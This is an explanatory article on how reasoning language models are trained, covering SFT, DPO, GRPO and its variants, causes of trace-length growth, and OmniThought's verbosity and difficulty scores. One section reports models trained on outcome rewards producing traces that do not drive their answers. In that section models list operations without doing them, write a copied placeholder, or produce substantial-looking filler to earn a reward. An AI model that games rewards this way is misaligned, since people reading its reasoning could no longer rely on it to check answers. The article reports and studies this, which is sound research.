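# Verbosity and Cognitive Difficulty of Reasoning as Training Signals Beyond Answer Correctness

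## Reasoning traces and how models are trained to produce them

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each new token depends on all the text before it. A model that writes out intermediate steps can therefore build on them, and models that do so at length often solve mathematics, programming and science problems that a model answering immediately gets wrong. Developers usually train these models with an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is correct. This reward doesn't measure whether the trace was too long, too short, or too advanced for another model learning from it. Researchers have begun to score those properties and to train models using the scores. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) did both in *Reasoning with OmniThought*,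 with a dataset of more than 2 million traces for 708,000 problems.

A program can separate a trace from its answer. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs*, Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) treat a finished output as a pair (r, a), where r is the trace and a is the answer that a program extracts. In *DeepSeek-R1*, which describes the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) made extraction easy by using a prompt template to instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. A grading program then compares the answer with the known solution and ignores the rest.

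### One answer, many traces

Different reasoning traces can reach the same right answer to a mathematics problem. Every problem in OmniThought has at least two traces that passed a correctness check. Cai and colleagues show how much such traces can differ using a standard first-year calculus exercise, the integral of $x e^x$, which is $(x-1)e^x + C$.

The shortest trace gives that result in one line. A slightly fuller one uses integration by parts, setting $u = x$ and $dv = e^x\,dx$, which gives $x e^x - \int e^x\,dx = x e^x - e^x + C$. A longer one states the general formula first, works through the same steps, and then differentiates $(x-1)e^x$ to confirm that the result is $x e^x$. The longest solves the problem twice, once by parts and once by expanding $e^x$ as an infinite series and integrating term by term, and then adds a general rule for $x^n e^x$, which the problem doesn't require.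 Verbosity is how elaborate a trace is, counting its explanations, checks and detours as well as the steps it needs. OmniThought grades it from 0 to 9.

All of these traces earn the same outcome reward, but they aren't equally valuable, and which is best depends partly on the solver. The differentiation adds only one line and would catch a slipped sign, so it is worth including for a model that often makes mistakes. The series expansion is harder to justify here.

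The other example is finding the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (4, 1) and (1, 3) by two different methods. One trace draws a 4-by-3 rectangle around the triangle and subtracts the areas of the three right-angled triangles left over (2, 1.5 and 3) from 12 to get 5.5. Another treats two sides as the vectors (4, 1) and (1, 3) and takes half the absolute value of their cross product, ½·|4·3 − 1·1|, which is also 5.5. The vector trace is shorter, but a reader has to know what a cross product is and why it measures area. Cognitive difficulty is how advanced the methods in a trace are, and so how capable a model must be to follow and reproduce it. OmniThought also grades this from 0 to 9.

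The contrast between geometry and vectors comes from an earlier paper by the same group, *Training Small Reasoning LLMs with Cognitive Preference Alignment* (2025). Cai, Wang and colleagues used it to argue that small models, those with under about 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), tend to solve problems differently from large ones, so copying a large model's traces can be a poor way to teach a small one. The triangle example only illustrates that claim, and testing it takes experiments. The example does show why token count can't stand in for difficulty, since the shorter trace is the harder one.

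### Supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's traces

Training changes a model's parameters, written θ, to make some outputs more probable and others less. Let $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the model, given the problem x, writes the output y, which includes both the trace and the answer. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the tokens in y, each conditional on x and the tokens before it.

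The most direct way to teach a model to reason is to show it finished reasoning. A strong model, the teacher, writes traces for a collection of problems; a checker throws out those with wrong answers; and a second model, the student, trains on what remains. When the examples come from a teacher model in this way the procedure goes by the name of distillation, and the training step itself is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It maximises the average log probability of the example's tokens:

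$$J_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the example and $y_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. At each position the student assigns a probability to the token the teacher generated, and the update raises that probability. DeepSeek trained its widely used R1-Distill students this way, using about 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1 for the versions built on Alibaba's Qwen models.

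*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a survey by Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), puts these methods into one form, in which training pushes each token's log probability up or down by some amount. In SFT the push is the same for every token, so a redundant check in the teacher's trace trains the student as strongly as the step that solved the problem. Filtering out wrong answers doesn't change this, because it only keeps or removes whole traces. When a problem has several correct traces, someone still has to choose among them, and that choice determines what kind of reasoning the student imitates.

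### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on comparisons. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, begin with a model that has normally gone through SFT and keep a frozen copy of it as the reference, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For each prompt they take two responses, of which a human labeller has marked one as better. The chosen response is $y_w$ and the rejected one $y_l$. For either response, the logarithm $\Delta(y) = \log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ measures how much more probable it has become since training began. Training then minimises

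$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l)]\big)\Big]$$

where σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one.

The formula is derived from the objective used by earlier methods, which fitted a separate reward model to human preferences and then used reinforcement learning to maximize the reward minus a penalty, weighted by β, for drifting from the reference model. Rafailov and colleagues observed that the optimal model for this objective assigns each response its reference probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$, where r is the reward, rescaled so the probabilities sum to one. Solving for r gives $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when one subtracts the rewards of two responses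 to the same prompt, which gives the loss above. Training with this loss requires no separate reward model and no sampling.

So β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss for each pair is log 2, about 0.69, whatever β is. To raise σ to 0.73, the gap between the two logarithms has to reach 10 if β is 0.1, the value that Cai and colleagues use with OmniThought, but only 2 if β is 0.5. The smaller β is, the further the model has to move from the reference before the loss levels off. The update for each pair is large while the model ranks the two responses in the wrong order and shrinks once the order is right. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's output degenerate.

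A preference pair can consist of two correct traces, with a verbosity or difficulty score determining which one is preferred. The mathematics does not require that a human supply the labels or that the rejected response be wrong.

### Group relative policy optimisation

Both methods so far learn from existing text. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own attempts and a reward grades them. *DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the variant that much later work on reasoning builds on. GRPO needs only a set of problems and a way to grade the attempts.

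For each problem the current model writes a group of G outputs: 64 in DeepSeekMath, 16 in DeepSeek-R1. Each output receives a reward. With an outcome reward on mathematics or code this is as simple as Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* puts it, 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The algorithm then compares each output with the rest of its group by subtracting the group's mean reward and dividing by its standard deviation:

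$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

The result, $A_i$, is the advantage of output i. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If 12 of 16 are correct, each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73, so the rarer outcome gets more weight in both cases.

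Every token in an output then receives that output's advantage. The update makes the tokens of above-average outputs more probable and those of below-average outputs less probable. Clipping removes the incentive to change a token's probability too far in a single step, and a penalty discourages drift from a reference model, much as in DPO. The original objective also divides each output's contribution by its length, which has side effects on how long traces become. Proximal policy optimisation, the older algorithm that GRPO replaced, trained a second network of comparable size to predict the expected reward. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves that memory and computation.

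Because the advantage applies to the whole output, training reinforces any pointless detour in a correct output along with everything else. And if all the attempts in a group are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This is a practical obstacle for small models on hard problems, since they may never produce the one correct attempt they need to start learning. Wang and colleagues note that supervised examples still help weaker models where reinforcement learning does not.

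Guo and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with GRPO and no prior SFT. They rewarded correct answers and use of the markers, and deliberately left the reasoning itself unconstrained. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, but its traces were hard to read and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the team also rewarded traces for the share of words in the intended language, whether or not the answer was correct, and accepted a slight loss of performance.

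In practice, developers combine the methods. DeepSeek-R1's training alternated between SFT and reinforcement learning, with two rounds of each. OLMo 3, a fully open model, went through SFT, then DPO, then a modified GRPO.

### How experiments measure the result

Most of the experiments on verbosity and difficulty report pass@1, the probability that a single attempt at a problem is correct. Because a model's output varies between attempts, researchers often estimate pass@1 by sampling k attempts per problem, taking the fraction that are correct, and averaging over problems. Cai and colleagues sampled 32 attempts per problem in their comparison of short, medium and long traces. Accuracy can be much higher under majority voting, which takes the most common sampled answer as the model's answer. Majority voting raised DeepSeek-R1-Zero's score from 77.9% to 86.7%.

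The score also depends on the test set-up. Hariri and colleagues insist that an evaluation tests the whole system, including the prompt, the sampling settings and the stopping rule. The stopping rule matters a good deal for work on trace length, because an output that hits the token limit before stating an answer counts as wrong. A tight limit therefore penalises verbose models even when their reasoning was heading towards the correct answer.

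Five benchmarks recur in this literature. For reference, the table gives scores for two models. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model often used as the student, come from Cai and colleagues' 2025 paper and were measured before any further training. The scores for DeepSeek-R1 are those Guo and colleagues reported.

| Benchmark | What it contains | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1 |
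|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems in arithmetic | 89.5 | not reported |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems from school mathematics competitions | 73.6 | 97.3 |
| AIME 2024 | Problems from a US invitational competition, with whole-number answers | 10.0 | 79.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry | 33.3 | 71.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming-contest problems, graded by running the code on test cases | 30.7 | 65.9 |

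The two LiveCodeBench figures come from different editions of the problem set and don't compare directly.

AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so chance has a large effect on scores. Each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and the small model's score of 10.0 amounts to three problems solved. For a model whose true pass@1 is 30%, the score from a single run can have a standard deviation of up to 8 points, compared with under 2 for a model at 80% on MATH-500. Averaging over many attempts per problem reduces this noise, but 30 problems still can't represent competition mathematics in general.

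These benchmarks are useful for testing small models but provide little information about the best current systems. DeepSeek-R1 was already close to the maximum score on MATH-500 by January 2025. A 7-billion-parameter student still has room to improve on most of them, so researchers can use them to detect the effect of changing its training data.

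## What a reward for correct answers leaves uncontrolled

Training a model only on whether its answers are right can produce poor reasoning in three ways. A correct answer earns the same reward whether the reasoning trace is short or long. The formula that turns rewards into updates can unintentionally favour some lengths over others. The model can also learn to answer correctly without relying on its trace, so that reading the trace reveals little about how it reached the answer. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not fix the others.

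### Indifference to length

A correct answer earns the same reward after 50 tokens of reasoning as after 2,000, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*. If a model trained with GRPO solves a problem in all 16 of its attempts, every advantage is zero, so the update does not favor a 300-token attempt over a 6,000-token one. Groups with zero advantages are common. In *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) sampled eight answers to each problem in two popular training sets. Only 46.9% of the problems in one set and 27.1% in the other drew both right and wrong answers. The rest gave no signal, and they include the easy problems on which shortening the reasoning would be safest.

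*DAPO* (2025), by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, deals with the wasted computation by sampling until the batch holds only problems where some of the model's answers are right and some are wrong. Adding this step raised a 32-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 42 to 50. But the step also discards the easy problems, so the model doesn't learn to solve them briefly.

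A reward for correct answers can change the length of reasoning traces even though it doesn't score length. If long attempts at the training problems succeed more often than short ones, the reward will lengthen the traces, and if they succeed less often, it will shorten them. A token limit also favors shorter traces, because attempts that hit it count as wrong. When the ByteDance team left such attempts out of the update, their model's AIME 2024 score rose from 30 to 36.

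Lee and colleagues found that a model's outputs became shorter even though the reward had no length term. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that already reasoned at length, with a reward for correctness and format. Its average output on MATH-500 fell 26%, from 5,553 tokens to 4,091, while accuracy stayed at 88.8%. On AIME 2025, output length fell 11%. The limit of 8,192 reasoning tokens during training may explain part of this, but probably not all of it, since Mu and colleagues found that further training under the same limit shortened another small model's outputs by only 5.6%.

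### Dividing each answer by its length

GRPO's objective has a length preference built into it. Leaving out the penalty for drifting from the reference model, training maximises the average, over the group's G outputs, of

$$J_i=\frac{1}{|o_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)$$

Here $|o_i|$ is the number of tokens in output i, $A_i$ is its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ is the current probability of its token t divided by the probability when the model generated it. Clipping applies once that ratio differs from 1 by more than ε. Apart from clipping, each token gets a weight of $A_i/|o_i|$.

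For example, a group might have two right answers and two wrong ones, with one of each 100 tokens long and the other two 400 tokens long. The mean reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1 for the right answers and −1 for the wrong ones. Leaving aside the factor 1/G, which is the same for all four, each token gets a weight of −1/100 in the short wrong answer and −1/400 in the long one. Training therefore penalises each token of the long wrong answer a quarter as much. It also encourages each token of the short right answer four times as much as each token of the long right answer.

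Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that this pushes a model towards short right answers and long wrong ones. They were questioning whether the steady growth of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's traces during training showed that the model was learning to reflect on its work, as many researchers had thought. They found that its base model already wrote phrases such as "wait" and "Aha" before any reinforcement learning, and that answers with more self-reflection weren't necessarily more accurate.

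They also objected to dividing by the standard deviation, which gives extra weight to problems the model nearly always solves or nearly always fails. The standard deviation is 0.5 when 8 of 16 attempts are correct and about 0.24 when only 1 is, so the same deviation from the mean counts about twice as much in the second case.

Their correction, Dr. GRPO (short for "GRPO Done Right"), removes both divisions. The advantage becomes the reward minus the group's mean, and the code divides every answer by the same constant, such as the token limit. To test it, they trained the base version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on competition mathematics with each algorithm. At first the traces lengthened under both as the reward rose. Under GRPO they kept lengthening after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth. On five mathematics benchmarks, Dr. GRPO produced much shorter wrong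 answers at similar accuracy. The divisions therefore explain only some of the growth, since traces still lengthened without them.

Liu and colleagues found the same flaw as GRPO's in all five open-source implementations of proximal policy optimisation (PPO) they examined. Each divides by response length, although PPO's published formula doesn't. Experiments that used PPO to reproduce R1-Zero's growth in response length therefore aren't independent evidence that longer traces emerge naturally.

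*DAPO*, which appeared four days before Liu and colleagues' paper, instead divides by the total number of tokens in the group. The four answers in the example have 1,000 tokens in total, so every token gets a weight of +0.001 or −0.001, and a long answer has more total influence than a short one. The ByteDance team made this change because, under GRPO, the model learns too little from each step of a good long solution, and very long failures, which often contain gibberish and repetition, are barely penalized. The change raised the AIME 2024 score only from 41 to 42, less than one problem on a 30-problem test, but the team kept it because training was more stable and length grew in a healthier way.

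Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, trace the growth in answer length to the earlier choice to spread one reward evenly over every token. They show that with right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO amounts to repeated supervised fine-tuning on the model's own answers, with positive weights for right answers and negative weights for wrong ones. In their experiments on GSM8K and Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, such fine-tuning performed about as well as GRPO. They regard length penalties as treating a symptom. However, spreading the reward evenly favours no particular length, and in their account too, scaling by length is what makes answers grow rather than shrink.

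### A different derivation

In *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025) agree that wrong answers push length up and right answers push it down, but they reject Liu and colleagues' explanation. They point out that a longer answer has a larger divisor but also more terms in the sum. They are right about the total weight, since each of the four answers in the example contributes +1 or −1 whatever its length. But this doesn't refute Liu and colleagues' argument, which is about the weight on each token, and that does shrink as the answer gets longer.

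Fatemi and colleagues explain the growth in answer length under GRPO by its effect on the token that ends an answer. When an answer is wrong, the update lowers the probability of all its tokens, including the one that ended it, so the model becomes more likely to continue at that point. When an answer is right, the model becomes more likely to stop there. This mechanism doesn't require dividing by length, so it could account for some of the growth that remains under Dr. GRPO. But they do rely on the division to show that a shorter right answer is reinforced more strongly than a longer one.

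They analyse PPO separately, because PPO estimates a different advantage for each token. A parameter λ, often 0.95, controls how far the final reward reaches back: it counts in full at the last token, at 95% for the token before, and so on. If R is the reward minus the value network's last prediction, these contributions add up to about $R/(1-\lambda)$, or 20R, for any answer of more than about 100 tokens. Averaging over an answer of T tokens then gives a loss of roughly

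$$L \approx -\frac{R}{T(1-\lambda)}$$

With R = −1, the loss is about 0.2 for a wrong answer of 100 tokens and 0.05 for one of 400. GRPO has the same fourfold difference, and in both cases it comes from averaging over the answer's length, a step that Liu and colleagues found in PPO code but not in PPO's formula. The two explanations therefore have more in common than the dispute suggests.

The experiments are more informative than the disagreement because they vary the difficulty of the training problems. Fatemi and colleagues first trained a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model with PPO on four olympiad problems that it never solved. Its answers grew longer as the loss fell. They then trained it on three sets of four AIME problems that the model solved 16%, 25% or 37.5% of the time. Accuracy rose and answers became shorter on every set, under both PPO and GRPO.

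This suggested a way to shorten traces with little extra training: a second phase on a few problems that the model can sometimes solve. After PPO on eight problems, the model's average output fell from 4,842 tokens to 1,965 on MATH-500, and from 12,104 to 6,752 on AIME 2024. Fatemi and colleagues describe accuracy as preserved, which slightly overstates the result. At both model sizes, 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 1.2 to 3.2 percentage points on each of three mathematics benchmarks. The overall average rose only because of large gains on a multiple-choice science test. The reward also depended on more than correctness. An answer without a final boxed result scored −1 and a boxed wrong answer −0.5, so running out of tokens before boxing an answer was penalized more than answering wrongly.

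When GRPO was used on four problems the model never solved, all the advantages were zero and only the penalty for drifting from the reference model remained. Outputs shrank to fewer than 80 tokens, probably because short outputs incur less of that penalty.

### An objective that shortens traces

A related algorithm, group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO), can change answer length in the opposite direction. GRPO computes a probability ratio for every token, whereas GSPO computes one for the whole answer, the geometric mean of the token ratios, and clips whole answers at a time. GSPO still divides its gradient by answer length.

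Liu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, trained the same 7-billion-parameter vision-language model with GRPO and GSPO, changing only the loss. Responses grew longer under GRPO and shorter under GSPO. They attribute this to the balance between right and wrong answers in each update. In GRPO, right and wrong answers contribute about equally, so the preference for short right answers and the preference for long wrong ones partly offset each other. GSPO's clipping removes far more tokens from the update. Because developers usually set the upper limit on the ratio looser than the lower one, clipping also removes more wrong answers than right ones. Right answers then dominate the update, and dividing by length favours the short ones among them.

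They corrected this by multiplying each answer's loss by its length, which cancels the division. A 7-billion-parameter text model's average response grew from 2,611 to 3,940 tokens, and its average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 41.3%. Removing the division lengthened responses in this experiment, whereas in Liu, Chen and colleagues' experiment it restrained their length. Neither result supports a general rule that an unbiased objective gives shorter reasoning.

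Response length also depended on the training data. GSPO shortened responses when the vision-language model trained on a general science dataset, but lengthened them when the researchers added 17,000 harder mathematics problems.

### When traces grow and when they shrink

None of the runs in this table used a reward designed to shorten correct answers, although some had token limits or penalties for very long outputs.

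| Experiment | Algorithm | Training problems | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | GRPO | Competition mathematics, from a base model | Keeps growing |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | Dr. GRPO | The same | Grows, then stays in check |
| Fatemi and colleagues | PPO | Four problems, never solved | Grows |
| Fatemi and colleagues | GRPO | Four problems, never solved | Collapses |
| Fatemi and colleagues | PPO and GRPO | Small sets, sometimes solved | Shrinks |
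| Lee and colleagues | GRPO | Mathematics, from a model that already reasons at length | Shrinks |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues | GSPO | General science | Shrinks |
| Liu, Yin and colleagues | GSPO | The same, plus harder mathematics | Grows |

Reasoning traces tend to grow when most attempts fail and the algorithm penalises those failures, and when the problems need more working than the model writes. They tend to shrink when the model already writes more than the problems need and solves them fairly often, when correct answers dominate the updates, and when a token limit makes long attempts fail. If every attempt gets the same result, GRPO's outcome reward has no effect, and any change in length comes from other terms in the objective.

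Longer traces during training are weak evidence that a model is learning to reason better, because they may instead reflect the algorithm, the choice of problems or the model's starting point. A developer who wants traces of a particular length has to control length explicitly, for instance by adding a length penalty to the reward.

### Traces that do not determine the answer

A trace of sensible length can still be irrelevant to the answer that follows it. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) introduces two measures to detect this.

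Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's prediction depends on its trace. Suppose the model answers question q with a trace of T tokens and an answer y. The researchers cut the trace off after k tokens, make the model answer at once, and record the probability $p_k$ that it assigns to y. Then

$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(\text{Bern}(p_k)\,\|\,\text{Bern}(p_T)\big)$$

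where Bern(p) is the distribution of a yes-or-no event with probability p, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. If the model gives y a probability of 90% from the start, CIR is close to zero. If the probability stays at 10% for the first half of the trace and then jumps to 90%, the divergence over that half is about 0.37 in natural logarithms, and CIR is about 0.18. Since CIR averages over every position, a long stretch of checking after the model has settled on its answer also lowers it.

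Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether someone else could get the answer from the trace alone. The researchers delete the answer from the trace, leaving $t'$, and ask a second model, GPT-4o-mini, to follow the trace to a conclusion. They do this once with the question and once without it:

$$\text{SR}=\mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}(q,t')=\hat{y}(t')\big]$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the second model's answer. SR is 1 when the two answers match and 0 when they differ. Yu and colleagues call this a permissive test, because a trace can pass it with steps missing.

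The main experiment used 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of automatically graded puzzles and exercises that includes matrix operations, small sudokus, ciphers and geometry. The tasks were selected because Qwen2.5-3B could already partly solve them. The model was then trained on them with GRPO and an outcome reward, using 20,000 examples per task and allowing up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning.

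CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. By the end, 18 tasks had a CIR below 0.1, which means the model had largely settled on its answer before writing the trace. On a matrix task, it learned to list planned operations without performing them. On futoshiki, a number-placement puzzle, one model's trace shrank to "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from the prompt. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

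Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason on many of these tasks, so they repeated the training with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, the model trained to reason was on average 5.3 points less accurate than the one trained to answer directly. Where either measure had ended high, training with reasoning gave an advantage of 18 points. Low scores on both measures therefore identify tasks where the trace contributed nothing to accuracy. That isn't always a fault, since a model may not need to reason through an easy question, but a reader who relies on the trace to check the answer would be misled.

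When Yu and colleagues corrected the length bias by replacing GRPO with Dr. GRPO on five of the tasks, the traces were just as uninformative.

The results come from small models and from tasks that models can often do without reasoning. A 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 3-billion-parameter Llama model also ended with low scores on many tasks, but SR generally improved with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where guessing rarely works, training Qwen2.5-3B raised CIR from 0.23 to 0.51, SR from 0.23 to 0.42 and accuracy from 11% to 56%. It is not yet known how often outcome rewards produce irrelevant traces in much larger models on difficult problems.

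Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct. One MATH question asks for the area of the region where $y \ge |x|$ and $y \le 3-|x|$, which is a square with diagonals of length 3 and an area of 4.5. The trained model's trace instead describes a triangle with corners at (−3, 3), (3, 3) and (1.5, 1.5), whose area also happens to be 4.5. The answer earns the full outcome reward, and a reader who hasn't seen the question could reach the same answer by following the trace.

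Yu and colleagues tested two remedies, one of which was a small amount of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning. For eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero, they had OpenAI's o3-mini write solutions as if teaching a student. They fine-tuned the small model on 2, 8, 64 or 512 of these solutions, without the final answers, and then repeated the same reinforcement learning as before.

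| Traces used first | Final CIR | Final SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | about 0.18 to 0.28 | about 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | about 0.4 | about 0.65 |
| 512 | about 0.4 | about 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without the traces and reached roughly 50% to 63% with larger sets of traces. So reasoning did help on these tasks, but the model had no workable way of reasoning about them, and an outcome reward alone didn't lead it to one.

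The other remedy needs no expert traces. It adds one of the measures to the reward, giving $r_{\text{outcome}}+\alpha\,\text{SR}$ or $r_{\text{outcome}}+\beta\,\text{CIR}$. Weights of 1.0 worked best. Rewarding either measure generally raised the other too, and accuracy stayed about the same as with the outcome reward alone. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its trace, so the researchers computed a stricter version that removes paraphrases of the question, and the gains persisted. The extra reward didn't reliably improve accuracy on tasks where the model's accuracy began near zero, because it carries no information about how to solve them.

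It can also encourage reasoning that only looks substantial. After training with the CIR reward, a model was asked for the fewest swaps needed to make a string of ones and zeros alternate. It wrote out two lists of mostly three-digit numbers, with no derivation, and concluded that the answer was 557.

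## How verbosity is scored

Selecting, rewriting or rewarding traces by verbosity requires a way to score it. Token count is exact and easy to compute, but the same count can indicate padding on one problem and too little working on another. In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran six reasoning models on standard benchmarks. The traces averaged 3,678 tokens on MATH-500 and 13,121 on AIME, so a 4,000-token trace is ordinary for MATH-500 but very short for AIME. Cai and colleagues cite this kind of difference between problems as a reason for not scoring OmniThought by length alone. They add that a trace can take many steps and still use few tokens if each step is simple.

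Token count also misses differences between traces of the same length. *Know When to Stop* (2026) analyzes 960 AIME traces from a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model. Accuracy fell as traces got longer, but among traces of similar length, the wrong ones contained more unproductive self-reflection.

### OmniThought's verbosity score

Cai and colleagues divide the Reasoning Verbosity (RV) scale into five bands. Their examples are the traces for the integral of $x e^x$ discussed earlier.

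| RV | Description | Trace for the integral |
|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | Little or no elaboration | The result in one line |
| 2–3 | Concise, with the necessary explanations | Integration by parts, without comment |
| 4–5 | Detailed and thorough | The formula for integration by parts, then its application and a simplified result |
| 6–7 | Extensive, with full justification | The same, plus a check by differentiation |
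| 8–9 | Exhaustive, with nested justifications and alternative approaches | Two methods and a general rule for $x^n e^x$ |

The judge is QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba that also wrote some of the traces. It receives the problem, the trace and the answer, and returns a whole number. Cai and colleagues combine this rating, $L_{RV}$, with a length term:

$$S_{RV}=\text{round}\big(\alpha L_{RV}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{norm}}\big)$$

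$$L_{\text{norm}}=9\cdot\frac{\log(L-L_{\min}+1)}{\log(L_{\max}-L_{\min}+1)}$$

Here L is the trace's token count, and $L_{\min}$ and $L_{\max}$ are the token counts of the shortest and longest traces in the dataset. The weight α is 0.5, so the final score is the average of the rating and the length term, rounded to a whole number.

The table shows how this works in a hypothetical example where the shortest trace has 500 tokens, the longest has 32,000, and the judge gives every trace a 6.

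| Tokens | Length term | Average with a rating of 6 | RV |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0 | 3.00 | 3 |
| 700 | 4.61 | 5.30 | 5 |
| 2,000 | 6.36 | 6.18 | 6 |
| 8,000 | 7.75 | 6.88 | 7 |
| 32,000 | 9.00 | 7.50 | 8 |

Going from 2,000 tokens to 8,000 raises the average by only 0.7. A logarithm is a reasonable choice, since 500 extra tokens change a short trace more than a long one. But subtracting the minimum before taking the logarithm makes the score rise extremely steeply near the minimum. In the example, going from 500 to 700 tokens adds 2.3 points, while going from 8,000 to 32,000 adds 0.6.

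Most traces in OmniThought probably lie on the flat part of the curve. Cai and colleagues randomly removed some problems with traces under 3,000 tokens to keep easy problems from dominating. With the assumed limits, every trace above 3,000 tokens has a length term between 6.8 and 9, so length can make the scores of two such traces differ by at most 1.1 points. The judge's rating accounts for most of the differences in their scores.

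The length term also depends on the shortest and longest traces in the dataset. If the longest trace had 64,000 tokens instead of 32,000, the length term for an 8,000-token trace would drop from 7.75 to 7.26. An RV of 6 may therefore not mean the same thing in two datasets, even with the same judge.

### Amount or fit

In the prompt, Cai and colleagues ask the judge to assess "how well the CoT's length and step complexity match the problem's inherent difficulty" (CoT means chain of thought). They explain that a good trace neither omits essential steps nor digresses, and that a hard problem may justify a long trace. They then give the five bands, which describe how much elaboration a trace contains, but no band represents the right amount.

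These instructions conflict. Suppose a trace uses 9,000 tokens to solve an olympiad problem and every step is necessary. A judge would give it an 8 or 9 if rating the amount of elaboration, but a low score if rating how much of it is superfluous. If a high score meant that the length suits the problem, both this trace and a one-line answer to "1 + 1 = ?" would deserve a 9.

In the examples for $x e^x$, the verbosity score follows the amount of elaboration. The conflict between the interpretations matters less when comparing traces for a single problem, because the difficulty is constant and any elaboration beyond the necessary steps is padding. Across problems of different difficulty, the interpretations can lead to different scores.

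The length term makes the score even more a measure of amount, because it ignores the problem. With the limits assumed above, an 8,000-token trace that the judge considered a good fit and rated 4 would still have a final RV of 6. Cai and colleagues used the same bands and formula in the May 2025 first version of their paper. The 2026 version adds the argument that the same length can suit one problem and not another, but the formula doesn't account for it. Although the abstract says the scores characterise the "appropriateness" of a trace's verbosity, RV is better understood as a measure of amount, which leaves the user to decide how much a given problem warrants.

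### How well judges agree

To test the judge, Cai and colleagues drew 10,000 traces at random. QwQ-32B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1 and the company's annotators rated each trace three times, and the researchers averaged the ratings. They did this for both RV and Cognitive Difficulty (CD), which has its own rubric. The table gives the mean absolute difference between QwQ-32B's ratings and the other raters'.

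| Compared with QwQ-32B | RV | CD |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 1.22 | 1.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.35 | 1.23 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

Cai and colleagues consider differences below 2 reasonable, but they don't report a correlation or the difference expected by chance. That difference depends on how widely the ratings vary. If ratings were equally common at every level from 0 to 9, two judges choosing at random would differ by 3.3 on average, so a difference of 1.22 would be good evidence that the actual judges respond to the same thing.

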